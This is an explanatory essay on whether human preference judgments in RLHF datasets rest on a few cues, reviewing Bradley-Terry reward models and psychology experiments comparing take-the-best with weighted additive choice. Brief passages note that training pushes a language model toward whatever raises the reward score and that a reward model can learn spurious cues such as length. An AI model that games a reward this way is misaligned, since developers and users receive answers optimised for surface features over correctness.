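# Do human preference judgments rest on a few cues, and what follows for reward learning

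## What the question means and how preference data are used

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its output. Developers use it because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to an open-ended request, but most people can pick the better of two answers. Developers collect many such comparisons, fit a statistical model to them, and then train a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to produce answers that the statistical model scores highly.

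It is less clear what people base these comparisons on. A person comparing two AI responses might weigh dozens of qualities, or might decide on two or three that are easily noticed. A cue is a feature of an option that a person can notice and use to judge it, such as length, directness or a visible error. If people judge by a few cues, this could affect how many comparisons developers need, what the fitted model learns from them, and what happens to an AI system trained against that model. But the claim that people judge by a few cues can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

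### From comparisons to a reward model

A preference dataset is a collection of prompts, each with two or more responses and a label marking the one a rater preferred. The rater may be a paid annotator or an ordinary user. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) divides dataset creation into three steps: someone writes a prompt, language models generate the candidate responses, and a person labels their preference. The second step limits what the labels can show. If both responses to every prompt are equally polite, no number of labels will show whether raters care about politeness. The paper therefore distinguishes a dataset's measurable preferences (features that vary between the responses) from its expressed preferences (features that predict the label).

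*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is a large public preference dataset from NVIDIA. Its prompts come from real conversations with chatbots, and two different models from a pool of 17 answered each one. Three to five raters independently scored each pair of responses from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero on the scale, and wrote a sentence or two of justification. For each pair, the team kept the three scores that agreed most, discarded the pair if those scores lay more than two points apart, and otherwise averaged them and rounded the result. This left 40,476 comparisons. The team released pairs that averaged out to a tie but did not use them to train reward models. This filtering makes the labels more consistent, but it probably also removes some pairs on which raters disagreed because they were looking at different cues,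 which makes the data less useful for studying how much raters differ.

Other labels come from users, who vote between two responses on sites such as Arena or inside a chatbot. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers usually reduce graded labels to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. "Chosen" means only that a response was preferred to the alternative shown, so both responses may be wrong.

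A reward model is a model trained on a preference dataset to give each response a score. In the common design, as Lambert describes it, developers take a language model and add a small final layer that outputs a single number. To connect the numbers to the labels they need a rule that turns two scores into a probability of choice, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If response A has score r(A) and response B has score r(B), then

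P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. If the scores are 1.2 and 0.2, the difference is 1, and the probability that a rater prefers the first response is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 0.73. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 give the same probability because only the difference matters.

Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the training procedure computes a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose the response with the higher score and 1.31 if the rater chose the other, so less probable choices change the scores more. The procedure uses no information about why the rater made a choice. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*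 (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a comparison that may show that one mushroom is better than another without showing that the color made the difference.

The link from scores to choices is also an assumption about people, and it can be wrong. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had people compare short stretches of behavior in a simulated grid world. Most earlier work had assumed that people prefer the stretch that collects more reward. Knox and colleagues kept the logistic function but replaced reward with a measure of how far each stretch departs from the best possible decisions. Their version predicted the human choices better, and it yielded reward functions that led to behavior closer to what people wanted. Their setting was far from chatbots, but for chatbots too, the same labels can yield different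 rewards under different theories of how people choose.

Once a reward model exists, the language model writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The reward model stands in for human raters, who will never see most of these responses, and training pushes the language model toward whatever raises the score.

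### Two rules for judging an answer

Suppose a rater compares two answers to a factual question. Answer A is correct, but it has no formatting and doesn't reach the point until its third paragraph. Answer B is direct and well formatted but wrong. For each of three cues (correctness, directness and formatting), an answer gets a 1 if it has the cue and a 0 if it lacks it.

Under a lexicographic rule, the rater compares the options on the most important cue and turns to the next cue only if they tie. A rater who puts correctness first picks A without considering directness or formatting. Take-the-best, a much-studied version of the rule, orders the cues by how well each predicts the right answer.

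Under a weighted additive rule, the rater judges each answer by a weighted sum of all the cues. With weights of 3 for correctness, 2 for directness and 2 for formatting, answer A gets 3 and answer B gets 4, so the rater picks B. Correctness has the largest weight, but B's directness and formatting together outweigh it. Psychologists call such a rule compensatory because strength on some cues can make up for weakness on another. *A new task format for investigating information search and organization* contrasts it with take-the-best, which makes no such trade-offs.

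If the weights were 5, 2 and 2, the weighted additive rater would also pick A, by 5 to 4, and we could not tell the two raters apart from that choice. Researchers therefore have to construct pairs for which the rules lead to different choices. In the hardest choices in *Performance of aging consumers in an e-commerce product choice task*, the weighted sum, a plain count of advantages and take-the-best each favored a different one of three washing machines. In the easiest choices, all three rules favored the same machine.

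The weighted additive rule fits the Bradley-Terry model. With the weighted sums as scores, 3 for A and 4 for B, the model predicts that raters choose B about 73 percent of the time. A strict lexicographic rater who ranks correctness first would choose A every time. A reward model that adds up cues would favor A only if it gave correctness a weight above 4, the combined weight of directness and formatting.

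Real instructions to raters mix the two rules. The guidelines that Wang and colleagues gave their raters list criteria in order of priority: overall helpfulness, correctness, coherence, then length and complexity of language. Length could decide a comparison only when the responses tied on everything above it. This is close to a lexicographic rule, but not strictly one, because overall helpfulness is itself a summary of all the other criteria. Yet 31.2 percent of the written justifications contain a word about length or detail, compared with 49.4 percent for correctness and 49.5 percent for coherence. That seems high for a tie-breaker, although the word list includes "detailed" and "thorough", which a rater may use to praise completeness.

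### Four things that "a few cues" can mean

The claim that human preferences rest on a few cues comes in four versions:

- Judgment-level sparsity: each single judgment uses few cues, though these may differ from one judgment to the next.
- Dataset-level sparsity: the same few features carry nearly all the weight across a whole dataset.
- Short-list prediction: a short list of features predicts the labels well.
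- Few values: people care about only a few things in the first place.

Each can be true while the other three are false, as some invented cases make plain.

Suppose raters decide every comparison on a single cue, but the cue changes with the request, such as rhyme for a poem, cooking time for a recipe, or the right statute for a legal question. If there are sixty such cues and each decides one comparison in sixty, judgment-level sparsity could hardly be stronger, yet the raters care about all sixty cues, which share the weight across the dataset. If the cues are unrelated, six of them would settle only a tenth of the comparisons, and guessing on the rest would bring overall accuracy to 55 percent.

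Dataset-level sparsity can arise from the responses instead of the raters. Let every rater weigh thirty qualities, and let a single model write both responses to each prompt, so that they match on twenty-eight of the qualities and differ slightly in length and formatting. Those two features then carry all the weight in the dataset. The raters still use and value thirty. And if the score difference is never more than 0.3, the Bradley-Terry model puts the more likely choice at 57 percent at most, so no list of features, short or long, can predict the labels well. (A researcher who compares the short list with the best achievable predictor, and not with certainty, would count this as a success. Studies differ in which yardstick they use.)

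A short list of cues can predict raters' preferences simply because those cues correlate with the qualities raters judge. Suppose raters weigh twenty qualities equally and ignore length, but one response in each pair comes from a stronger model that does better on all twenty and also writes more. Length alone would then predict every clear-cut label, even though no rater considered it. Length here is a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the preference label in the data without making a response better. A reward model fitted to these labels could easily learn to reward length.

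Finally, people may want only one thing, such as a true answer, but be unable to observe it directly. They then have to infer it from cues, like whether the answer cites sources, contradicts itself, or gives specific figures. Suppose there are twenty-one such cues, all of equal weight, each favoring one response or the other independently of the rest. Every judgment then uses twenty-one cues even though people value only one thing, and any four of the cues predict the winner only about 63 percent of the time.

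In practice, the easiest mistake is to assume that if single judgments depend on few cues, the whole dataset does too. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, motivate their theory with the observation that preferences usually depend on "only a small set of critical factors in a given context", such as price, camera and interface for a smartphone buyer. This is judgment-level sparsity, but their theory makes the stronger assumption that a single list of weights, at most k of them nonzero, applies to all comparisons. Their result about sample complexity, the number of comparisons needed to learn a preference to a given accuracy, relies on this stronger assumption. In the case of the sixty cues, each judgment needs only one cue, but all sixty have nonzero weights across the dataset, so k is 60.

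Differences between raters can also make pooled judgments a poor guide to the cues each person uses. In an example from Peng and colleagues, a chef and a collector may each judge mushrooms by a single quality, the chef by taste and the collector by exotic looks. Pooling can even hide a cue that everyone uses. If half the raters always choose the shorter response and half always choose the longer, length decides every comparison, but its average weight is zero. *Classifying strategy use in multiattribute subjective choice*, which studies choices between political candidates, finds that differences in strategy between individuals can affect how important an attribute appears in pooled data.

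### Which evidence bears on which claim

Testing whether a single judgment rests on only a few cues requires data on individual people's choices, preferably from experiments that control the cues. *Contrasting holistic-compensatory with probabilistic heuristic strategies in multi-attribute decisions* (Atun, de Gardelle and Usher, 2026) studies choices of this kind, such as between a cheaper apartment and one closer to work. The answer need not be the same for everyone. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) estimated how much each feature influenced each participant's decisions and found that some participants used very few features while others used many.

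A preference dataset on its own is weak evidence of how many cues raters use, even when an analysis of it produces a small number. Movva and colleagues describe each pair of responses with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a numerical representation as a combination of a few active features drawn from a larger list. Their list has 32 features, of which about four are active for any pair. But the researchers set that number themselves, and the active features describe how the two responses differ, not what the rater looked at.

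Evidence for dataset-level sparsity comes from estimating how much weight each feature carries over many comparisons and checking those estimates across topics and raters. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) claims this kind of sparsity, with a small set of preferences that holds up both over a whole dataset and within single topics. Such a result would not show how many of those preferences a person uses in a given comparison.

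Short-list prediction is the easiest of the four to test. A researcher fits a simple model to a handful of features and checks how often it predicts the labels correctly on new comparisons. Success does not show that the features caused the choices, as Movva and colleagues note about their own features. They add that a model can learn a feature that is not causal, which is the more worrying point for reward learning because it applies equally to reward models.

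Preference labels alone cannot show whether people have only a few values, because they carry no information about anything that did not vary between the responses. Answering that question also requires an independent record of what people care about. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) use data of this kind from 1,396 people, who first said how much various attributes of AI responses mattered to them and then rated actual responses. Even in such data, stated priorities are not directly comparable to ratings, because people state them as broad qualities, such as being factual, which a reader has to infer from cues in the text. A person with few priorities may therefore still need many cues to apply them.

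## Experiments on how people choose between options with several attributes

For more than fifty years, psychologists have studied how many cues people use in a single judgment. In a typical experiment, a person chooses between options such as stocks, gambles or apartments, all described by the same short list of attributes. (Researchers tend to say "attribute" when people state what they like and "cue" when people infer what is correct, but both count as cues here.) Because the experimenters control the list, they can record which attributes a person looks at and decide exactly how the options in a pair differ, neither of which is possible with an ordinary preference dataset.

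### The strategies, step by step

The psychologist Amos Tversky proposed one of the oldest procedures, the lexicographic semiorder, in 1969. It adds a tolerance to the lexicographic rule, so that small differences count as ties. This can make preferences circular. Suppose a shopper compares laptops on price first, ignoring differences below $50, and then on battery life. Laptop X costs $600 and runs for 6 hours, Y costs $640 and runs for 8, and Z costs $680 and runs for 10. The shopper prefers Y to X and Z to Y, because the prices count as tied and the preferred laptop runs longer. But the shopper prefers X to Z, because the $80 difference in price is too large to ignore. No set of scores can reproduce these choices, since Y would have to score above X, Z above Y, and X above Z. A reward model that gives each option one score would therefore misrepresent this shopper, however much data it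 had.

Tversky also proposed elimination by aspects (1972), which suits choices among many options. The person takes a cue, sets a minimum for it, drops every option that falls short, and repeats this with further cues until one option remains. In Tversky's version the order of the cues is random, but important cues are more likely to come early. Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, simulated a version that takes the cues in order of importance.

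Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein introduced the take-the-best heuristic in 1996 for inferences that have a right answer, such as which of two cities is larger. Someone using it checks cues in order of validity and picks the option favored by the first cue that differs between the two. A cue's validity is the share of correct answers it gives among the pairs on which it differs. In the original version, someone who recognizes only one of the options picks that one. Experiments with fictional companies leave this step out.

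The priority heuristic, which Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig published in 2006, applies the same idea to gambles. For gambles without losses, the person first compares the smallest possible gains and stops if they differ by at least a tenth of the largest possible gain. Otherwise the person compares the chances of those smallest gains and stops if they differ by at least ten percentage points. If they don't, the person compares the largest gains. For example, one experiment offered a choice between $3,000 for certain and an 80 percent chance of $4,000. The smallest gains are $3,000 and nothing, which differ by more than $400, a tenth of the largest gain, so the heuristic favors the certain $3,000. In the original experiment, 80 percent of people chose it. This doesn't show that they stopped after one reason, because other reasons often favor the same gamble. When experimenters varied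 how many other reasons favored the same gamble, people's choices and decision times changed a good deal.

Tallying is the weighted additive rule without the weights. The person counts the cues in favor of each option and picks the option with the higher count.

Three of these rules can give different results for the same pair of options. Suppose four experts with known past records predict whether each of two stocks will do well (+) or badly (−).

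| Expert | Past predictions correct | Stock A | Stock B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | + | − |
| 2 | 75% | − | + |
| 3 | 70% | − | + |
| 4 | 55% | + | − |

Someone who uses take-the-best looks at Expert 1, sees a difference and chooses A. Someone who tallies finds two pluses on each side and has to guess. Someone who uses the weighted additive rule can sensibly weight each expert by how far their accuracy exceeds 50 percent, the level expected by chance. The weights are then 30, 25, 20 and 5, which gives stock A 35 and stock B 45, so this person chooses B. If the experts make their mistakes independently and the stocks are otherwise equally promising, B is the better stock with a probability of about 59 percent. Take-the-best therefore picks the stock less likely to be better, but it uses only one expert's opinion, while the other two rules use four.

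### How experimenters tell the strategies apart

One method, called process tracing, is to record what people look at as they choose. Payne and colleagues used a program called Mouselab, which hides each piece of information behind a box on the screen. A box opens when the person moves the pointer onto it and closes when the pointer leaves, so the program records what the person looked at, in what order and for how long. The order matters because someone who adds up weighted values tends to finish one option before starting the next, while someone with a lexicographic rule compares all the options on one cue. Payne and colleagues summarized the order in an index that runs from −1, when every move stays on the same cue, to +1, when every move stays on the same option.

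People can look at a piece of information without using it, and the order in which they look depends partly on the screen layout. Ettlin, Bröder and Henninger (2014), in *A new task format for investigating information search and organization*, point out that people tend to search along the rows of a table, in the direction they read, and that they compare options cue by cue more often when each row holds one cue.

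The other method uses people's choices. Experimenters take pairs on which the strategies give different answers and count how many of each person's choices fit each strategy. In *Take the Best or Look at the Rest?*, Newell and Shanks used pairs such as 1-0-0-0 against 0-1-1-1, where each digit shows whether a company does well on one of four cues and the best cue comes first. A person who follows take-the-best has to choose the first company, although the other three cues favor the second. Such pairs are scarce, and take-the-best gave the wrong answer on only 8 of the 120 possible pairs in their task.

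### When looking has a price

To study time pressure, Payne and colleagues had 16 students make 40 choices, each among four gambles with four possible outcomes. The four gambles in each choice had the same outcome probabilities, so the probabilities served as weights. For half of the choices, the students had only 15 seconds. The limit cut the number of boxes they opened per choice from 35.0 to 16.7, counting repeat visits, and the time they spent on each box from 0.67 to 0.49 seconds. The share of time they spent on the most probable outcome rose slightly, from 37 to 40 percent.

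The evidence that the students switched strategies is weaker. The index of search order moved from −0.22 to −0.28, toward comparing gambles cue by cue, a change just short of conventional statistical significance. It did not move for ten other students who had a 25-second limit. Payne and colleagues suggest that people under time pressure first speed up, then concentrate on part of the information, and change strategy only if that is not enough. The students also made nearly 17 openings in 15 seconds, far more than they would need to judge by one cue.

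The spread of the weights had a larger effect than time pressure. When one outcome was much more probable than the rest, the index moved from −0.12 to −0.37, and the students divided their time far less evenly among the outcomes. This makes sense because the remaining cues can seldom outweigh one that carries most of the weight.

The price of information has a clearer effect than time. In 2000 the psychologist Arndt Bröder had people play a stock market game in which they could buy up to four facts about two companies before choosing between their shares. Newell and Shanks report that Bröder classified about 65 percent of the players as users of take-the-best when facts were expensive, and about 15 percent when they were cheap or free. The game also favored take-the-best in other ways, because Bröder told the players how good a cue each fact was and let them buy the facts only in that order.

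Newell and Shanks removed both restrictions. In their first experiment, 16 people had to learn the value of the cues from experience and could buy them in any order for a penny each. A correct choice paid five pence in one group and ten in the other, so information was relatively more expensive for the first group. That group bought an average of 1.36 cues per choice, and the other bought 2.54. Take-the-best stops searching once it finds a cue on which the companies differ, but the first group kept buying after that point in 15 percent of trials and the second group in 64 percent. Only one of the 16 people behaved as take-the-best predicts throughout.

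Newell and Shanks set up their last experiment to favor take-the-best. They told the 24 participants which cues were most useful and removed chance, so that the better company always won. Sixteen participants searched the cues in the right order, and 11 of those rarely bought more than they needed. Participants bought just under two cues per choice on average, compared with about 1.7 for someone using take-the-best perfectly. One participant who bought all four cues every time earned £0.75, while another who was equally accurate but never bought an unnecessary cue earned £3.47.

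High prices may lead people to buy fewer cues whether or not ignoring information is wise. *Challenging some common beliefs* (Bröder and Newell, 2008) describes experiments that separate the effect of price from the effect of payoff. Bröder and colleagues kept the price of a cue constant and varied how much take-the-best would earn relative to weighting. Across 11 conditions, the share of people who used take-the-best rose with its relative payoff (the correlation was 0.83). Many people evidently notice when extra cues are not worth buying, though in every condition a sizable minority used the less profitable strategy.

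### When everything is in view

Newell and Shanks gave their last group the eight misleading pairs twice, first on the screen, where each cue cost a penny, and then on paper, where every cue was visible and free. Of the 24 people, 11 gave the take-the-best answer to all eight pairs on the screen, but only 2 did on paper. Most of those who had relied on a single cue therefore stopped doing so, though practice may explain part of the change because the paper version always came second.

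Glöckner and Betsch (2008), in *Multiple-Reason Decision Making Based on Automatic Processing*, used this kind of result to object to the research on time pressure. In Mouselab, people open boxes with a mouse to see information, which takes time. A person with a few seconds may therefore use few cues because there is no time to open more boxes, even if combining the cues would be easy. They ran three experiments, including one that showed all the information at once and another that used standard Mouselab under several time limits. They found that people could make weighted additive choices extremely quickly as long as nothing restricted their search.

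Later studies mostly found similar results. In *Fast and effective* (2018), Brusovansky and colleagues asked participants to choose quickly, and classified 59 percent of them as using the weighted additive rule and 29 percent as using take-the-best. The participants who weighted the cues were more accurate and no slower.

The margin was smaller in a brain-recording study. Wichary, Magnuski and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Signatures of Rational and Heuristic Choice Strategies*, asked people which of two diamonds was more expensive. Participants could call up six cues, such as size and color, one at a time in order of validity and at no cost. Although the researchers used a computer to search for items on which weighting and take-the-best disagreed, such items made up only 39 percent of the trials. On those trials, weighting predicted 60 percent of the choices and take-the-best the other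 40 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent each, so this is modest support for weighting. The cues were also nearly equal in validity (0.71 to 0.60), which favors weighting. Only 16 people supplied usable recordings. On average, participants looked at 4.7 of the 6 cues.

Besides recording choices, Wichary and colleagues measured the P3, an electrical brain response that begins about a quarter of a second after a person sees something important and is larger when the person pays more attention to it. The P3 was about equally strong for each successive cue in people whose choices leaned toward weighting, but it shrank from one cue to the next in people who leaned toward take-the-best. The number of cues people called up did not differ reliably between strategies, and a record of what they looked at would not have shown the difference in how much attention they paid.

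In *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, Forst and Glöckner (2026) tested whether people weigh cues quickly only when they judge intuitively, and go through them one at a time when they think carefully. They had 128 people choose between stocks using four experts' predictions, all visible at once. They told half to decide spontaneously and as fast as possible, and the other half to reflect and take their time. The second group took longer and came closer to the statistically best choices, but the mix of strategies was the same in both groups.

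For most people in both groups, the best-fitting model was a network in which the cues act on the options all at once. Glöckner and Betsch (2008) had proposed it in *Modeling option and strategy choices with connectionist networks* as part of a theory that combines automatic and deliberate thinking. Each cue and each option is a node. A cue raises the activation of options it favors and lowers that of options it counts against, the options act back on the cues, and the process repeats until the activations settle and one option is ahead. Under step-by-step rules, where a person weighs cues one by one, every extra cue adds time, but in the network an extra cue that agrees with the others can make the decision faster. Forst and Glöckner therefore analyzed decision times and confidence ratings as well as choices.

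### Memory, distraction and the number of cues

Having to recall information from memory can make it harder to obtain, as can having to pay for it or uncover it with a mouse. Bröder and Newell describe experiments in which participants memorized details about the suspects in an invented crime and later judged which of two suspects was more likely to be guilty. Take-the-best was much more common than when the same kind of information was shown on a screen, and a demanding second task made it more common still. People classified as using take-the-best also took longer to decide when they had to recall more cues before finding a difference. A rater who reads two long AI responses in turn is in a partly similar position, because by the end of the second they must rely on memory for much of the first.

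Distraction had the opposite effect when the information was on the screen. Bröder and a colleague had half of their participants count how often the number nine came up in a stream of digits while they chose between stocks. Only 26 percent of these participants used take-the-best, compared with 60 percent of the others. Take-the-best paid slightly better in this game, and Bröder and Newell think the distracted players couldn't work that out. They think combining several visible cues takes little effort, and that deciding which strategy to use is harder. If so, tired or distracted raters won't necessarily rely on fewer cues.

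The number of options and cues should matter as well. Payne and colleagues counted the elementary steps each rule requires, such as reading a value or comparing two values, and found that the weighted additive rule needs 28 on average for two options with two attributes and 400 for eight options with eight. Earlier work by Payne had shown that people simplify more as the number of options grows. Bröder and Newell concluded that weighing takes little effort, but they warn that their evidence comes from tasks with at most three options and six cues, nearly all of them yes-or-no. Lisovoj and Glöckner, in *Fast Weighted Compensatory Information Integration Also in Highly Complex Decisions that Include Biasing Factors*, have since studied more complex choices, with 212 participants and 55,640 decisions, and found that people weigh cues quickly there too. A pairwise comparison of AI responses has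 only two options, which favors weighing, but it may have far more cues than any of these tasks.

### The dispute over simple rules

Gigerenzer and his colleagues describe the mind as an adaptive toolbox, a collection of simple rules that each suit some kind of task. They argue that ignoring cues reduces accuracy only slightly and can even improve it. In a much-cited comparison, they tested several rules for judging which of two German cities is larger. When fitted to all 83 cities, regression, which finds the best weights for all the cues, was right for 74.3 percent of pairs and take-the-best for 74.2 percent. When the rules were fitted to half of the cities and tested on the other half, take-the-best was right for 72.2 percent and regression for 71.9 percent. Weights that fit one sample closely partly reflect chance patterns in that sample. The difference is tiny, but take-the-best used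 much less information.

Simulations by Payne and colleagues also found that shortcuts can be nearly as accurate as the weighted additive rule, but no single shortcut did well everywhere, so a person would have to pick the right one each time. They measured accuracy on a scale where random choice scores 0 and the weighted additive rule scores 1. When the weights were very unequal, a lexicographic rule scored about 0.90 with about 40 percent of the steps the weighted additive rule needed. When the weights were similar and some options were worse than others in every respect, adding up unweighted values scored 0.89 with about half of the steps. Under a severe limit on the number of steps, elimination by aspects was the most accurate rule in three of four environments, because it covers every option before the limit is reached.

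Critics reply that a rule's accuracy in a simulation is no evidence that people use it. Even in conditions that favored take-the-best, Newell and Shanks never found that nearly everyone used it. Bröder and Newell describe another experiment, by Newell and colleagues, in which 38 percent of participants kept paying for an objectively useless cue. People also seem to start by weighing cues. In *The environment matters*, an experiment with individuals and two-person teams, participants did better from the outset in an environment that suited the weighted additive rule, and had to learn to use take-the-best where it worked better.

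The simplicity of take-the-best is also in question. Applying the rule may take only one step, but someone has to work out the order of the cues first, which can take a great many observations. In the first experiment by Newell and Shanks, only one of the 16 participants both searched the cues in the right order and rated their usefulness correctly afterwards, and that person guessed without buying anything in 68 percent of trials.

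The defenders' best answer comes from Gigerenzer and his co-author Peter Todd, who argue that a task with all the information laid out cannot test a theory about how people search for information. Newell and Shanks, who are otherwise critical, accept this and see the difference between their screen and paper results as support for it. The two camps therefore disagree less about the data than about whether ordinary life is more like experiments in which people must obtain each fact or those in which the facts are already in front of them.

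Bröder and Newell suggest that people may all use a single process, gathering evidence until it favors one option strongly enough, and differ only in how much evidence they require. Someone with a low threshold stops after one cue and appears to use take-the-best, while someone with a high threshold appears to use the weighted additive rule. At the time of their review, researchers could not tell from the data whether people use this single process or a toolbox of distinct strategies. The distinction makes little difference to the number of cues in a judgment, because on both accounts people use fewer cues when they are harder to get.

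### From stock tips to AI responses

The experiments on fast weighing gave people a table of pluses and minuses, whereas a rater who compares two AI responses has to find the cues in prose. Raters may therefore not weigh many cues, even though they see both responses in full and don't have to look anything up. Ettlin and colleagues note that people rarely encounter information in tables outside the laboratory. They describe an experiment in which some participants could reorganize the information on scratch paper and others could not. Of those with paper, 94 percent evaluated the options one at a time, as the weighted additive rule requires, compared with 40 percent of those without. Organizing information thus takes effort beyond that of looking it up.

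For raters, the time needed to check a cue also differs greatly between cues, whereas every cue in the stock games of Newell and Shanks cost a penny. A rater can see at a glance which response is longer or has headings, but may need ten minutes to check whether a quoted statute exists. If the findings on search costs carry over, raters will readily combine several cues that are quick to check and often skip the slow ones. Counting the cues they used would then make their judgments look thorough, even though they had left out correctness, the most important cue.

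Payment could strengthen this tendency. Raters who earn a fixed amount per comparison earn less per hour the longer they spend checking. Payne, Bettman and Luce studied pressure of this kind in *When time is money*, where delay lowered what a choice was worth. People generally adapted, but those told to aim for accuracy ended up with lower expected payoffs than those told to save effort. Unlike these participants, a rater who hurries is paid the same for a worse label, and the developer bears the loss.

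Raters also lack the feedback that taught participants in the stock games which cues to trust. Newell and Shanks showed participants after every choice which share had done better, but a rater seldom learns whether the preferred answer was true. Even with feedback, people are slow to give up a strategy that has become routine. Bröder and Newell describe a game in which the payoffs changed after 80 trials to favor a different strategy. Most players kept using their old strategy, and a hint about the change helped only slightly. A rater who has spent a morning judging answers about recipes may well apply the same habits when judging answers to a medical question.

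Researchers face a related difficulty, because their models can include only the cues they thought of. Johnson and Reimer (2024), in *Democrats and Republicans choose solar panels in very similar ways*, showed 363 Americans 48 offers of solar panels, each with a description and photograph of the house. Take-the-best predicted 64 percent of the choices, the weighted additive rule 65 percent and tallying 62 percent. For 201 people, none of the three models reached the researchers' threshold of 75 percent. Many of these people had probably used cues that the models left out, since 50 participants mentioned the weather or the location and others mentioned how the panels would look. Two pages of free text offer far more cues than the six attributes in these models, so a model's poor fit to judgments of such text could easily mean that the researcher's list is incomplete.

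Rating an AI response combines inference and preference, which most experiments study separately. Predicting which stock will rise is inference, and experimenters can measure how well each cue predicts the answer. When people choose an apartment or decide which patient should receive a donated kidney, they set their own weights, and nobody can mark the choice as wrong. Bröder and Newell see similar patterns in inference and preference, which gives some reason to expect search costs to matter for both. But a rater has to infer whether an answer is correct and also decide whether its tone and style are pleasing, and the same cue can affect both judgments. For example, a rater may enjoy a confident tone and also take it as a sign that the answer is right. The label records only which response won, so it doesn't separate these two effects.

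## Why choices alone seldom show how many cues were used

Quite different ways of deciding can produce the same preference labels. When several explanations fit the data equally well, more data of the same kind cannot show which one is right. Statisticians call this an identification problem.

Suppose two raters both weight correctness, directness and formatting in the ratio 3 to 2 to 1. Answer A is better on correctness and formatting, and answer B is better on directness. The first rater looks at a single cue, picked at random with probability proportional to its weight, and so chooses A four times in six. The second rater adds up the weights favoring each answer, gets 4 for A and 2 for B, and chooses each answer with probability proportional to its total, so also chooses A four times in six. Their choice probabilities match however the three cues are split between the answers, so a million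 such labels would not show whether a rater used one cue per judgment or three.

### A one-cue chooser that looks like a weigher

The example uses cues that simply favor one answer or the other. Atun and colleagues found much the same problem with graded cues. They simulated choices between two job candidates, A and B, each rated from 1 to 9 on three attributes with importance weights of 3, 2 and 1. One simulated chooser calculated the weighted difference

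V = 1/2 (A₁ − B₁) + 1/3 (A₂ − B₂) + 1/6 (A₃ − B₃)

and picked A if V plus some random error was positive. The other looked at only one attribute per choice, the first with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/3 and the third with probability 1/6, and picked the candidate with the higher rating on it. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to each chooser's decisions to estimate how much weight each attribute carried. The two sets of weights were nearly identical, and the same was true with four and five attributes.

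The one-attribute chooser was less accurate than people, however. It picked the candidate with the higher weighted total 73 percent of the time with three attributes and 67 percent with five, while people in earlier experiments managed about 85 percent. Atun and colleagues therefore added a threshold, so that the chooser drew another attribute if the candidates differed too little on the one it had just drawn. With a threshold of three points, its accuracy rose to 83, 80 and 77 percent for three, four and five attributes. Much higher thresholds made it less accurate, because it then often decided by the last attribute drawn, which tends to be the least important.

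This improved chooser still never combined two attributes, but the usual test mistook it for a weigher. That test uses pairs on which weighting and take-the-best disagree, and its results favored weighting in 85, 79 and 74 percent of cases. Earlier studies that relied on this test may therefore have misclassified some people who used one cue at a time as weighers.

### What response times added

The two choosers should differ in how long they take. Atun and colleagues illustrated this with two pairs of candidates:

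| Attribute (weight) | Pair 1: A | Pair 1: B | Pair 2: A | Pair 2: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (3) | 8 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Second (2) | 2 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Third (1) | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Weighted average | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.3 |

Candidate A leads by a third of a point in both pairs, so a weigher should find the pairs equally hard and take equally long over each. Someone who looks at one attribute should be faster on the first pair, where the candidates differ by at least four points on every attribute, than on the second, where they differ by two points or not at all. The gap in time should be larger if the chooser needs a minimum difference to decide, because smaller differences make the chooser draw again. The researchers call the spread of the differences within a pair its polarization. In their simulations, decision time fell as polarization rose for the simple one-attribute chooser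 (a correlation of −0.18) but not for the weigher (0.01).

They then tested 54 people in Paris, who each made 450 choices between job candidates with three, four or five attributes. The participants knew the weights, had three to five seconds per choice, and learned after each one whether they had been right. They were right 84 percent of the time and typically took 1.5 seconds. The usual test classified 69 percent of them as weighers with three or four attributes and 63 percent with five. To be classified as a weigher, a person only has to side with weighting in more than half of the conflicting pairs. On average, participants' choices on those pairs agreed with weighting 62 percent of the time with three attributes, 57 percent with four and 56 percent with five.

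Some of the weighers chose too accurately to have used only one attribute. With three attributes, 16 of the 37 did better than any version of the one-attribute model could, as did 9 of 37 with four attributes and 13 of 34 with five. For the rest, weighting and the one-attribute model with a threshold fitted about equally well, so their choices don't show whether they used one attribute or several.

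Response times could distinguish people who used one attribute from those who weighed several. The one-attribute account predicts faster responses as polarization rises. Among the remaining people, this speed-up did not appear, as the average correlation between polarization and response time was 0.05, 0.01 and −0.02 for the three levels of difficulty. Their response times did depend on the weighted difference between the candidates. Their confidence fell slightly as polarization rose, whereas someone looking at one attribute should feel more confident when the gap on it is large. A second experiment with 63 people in another country also found no speed-up, although it classified only 51 percent as weighing the attributes when there were three and 40 percent when there were four.

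These results are strong evidence against one alternative to weighting, at least for this task. They do not show that people calculate a weighted sum, because any process that responds to the overall balance of the cues, including Glöckner and Betsch's network model, would pass the same test.

The people classified as users of take-the-best were slower and less confident when the other attributes favored the candidate they rejected, even after Atun and colleagues allowed for the size of the gap on the first attribute. They had evidently noticed cues that they then overruled, which would be missed by counting only the cues that change a person's choices.

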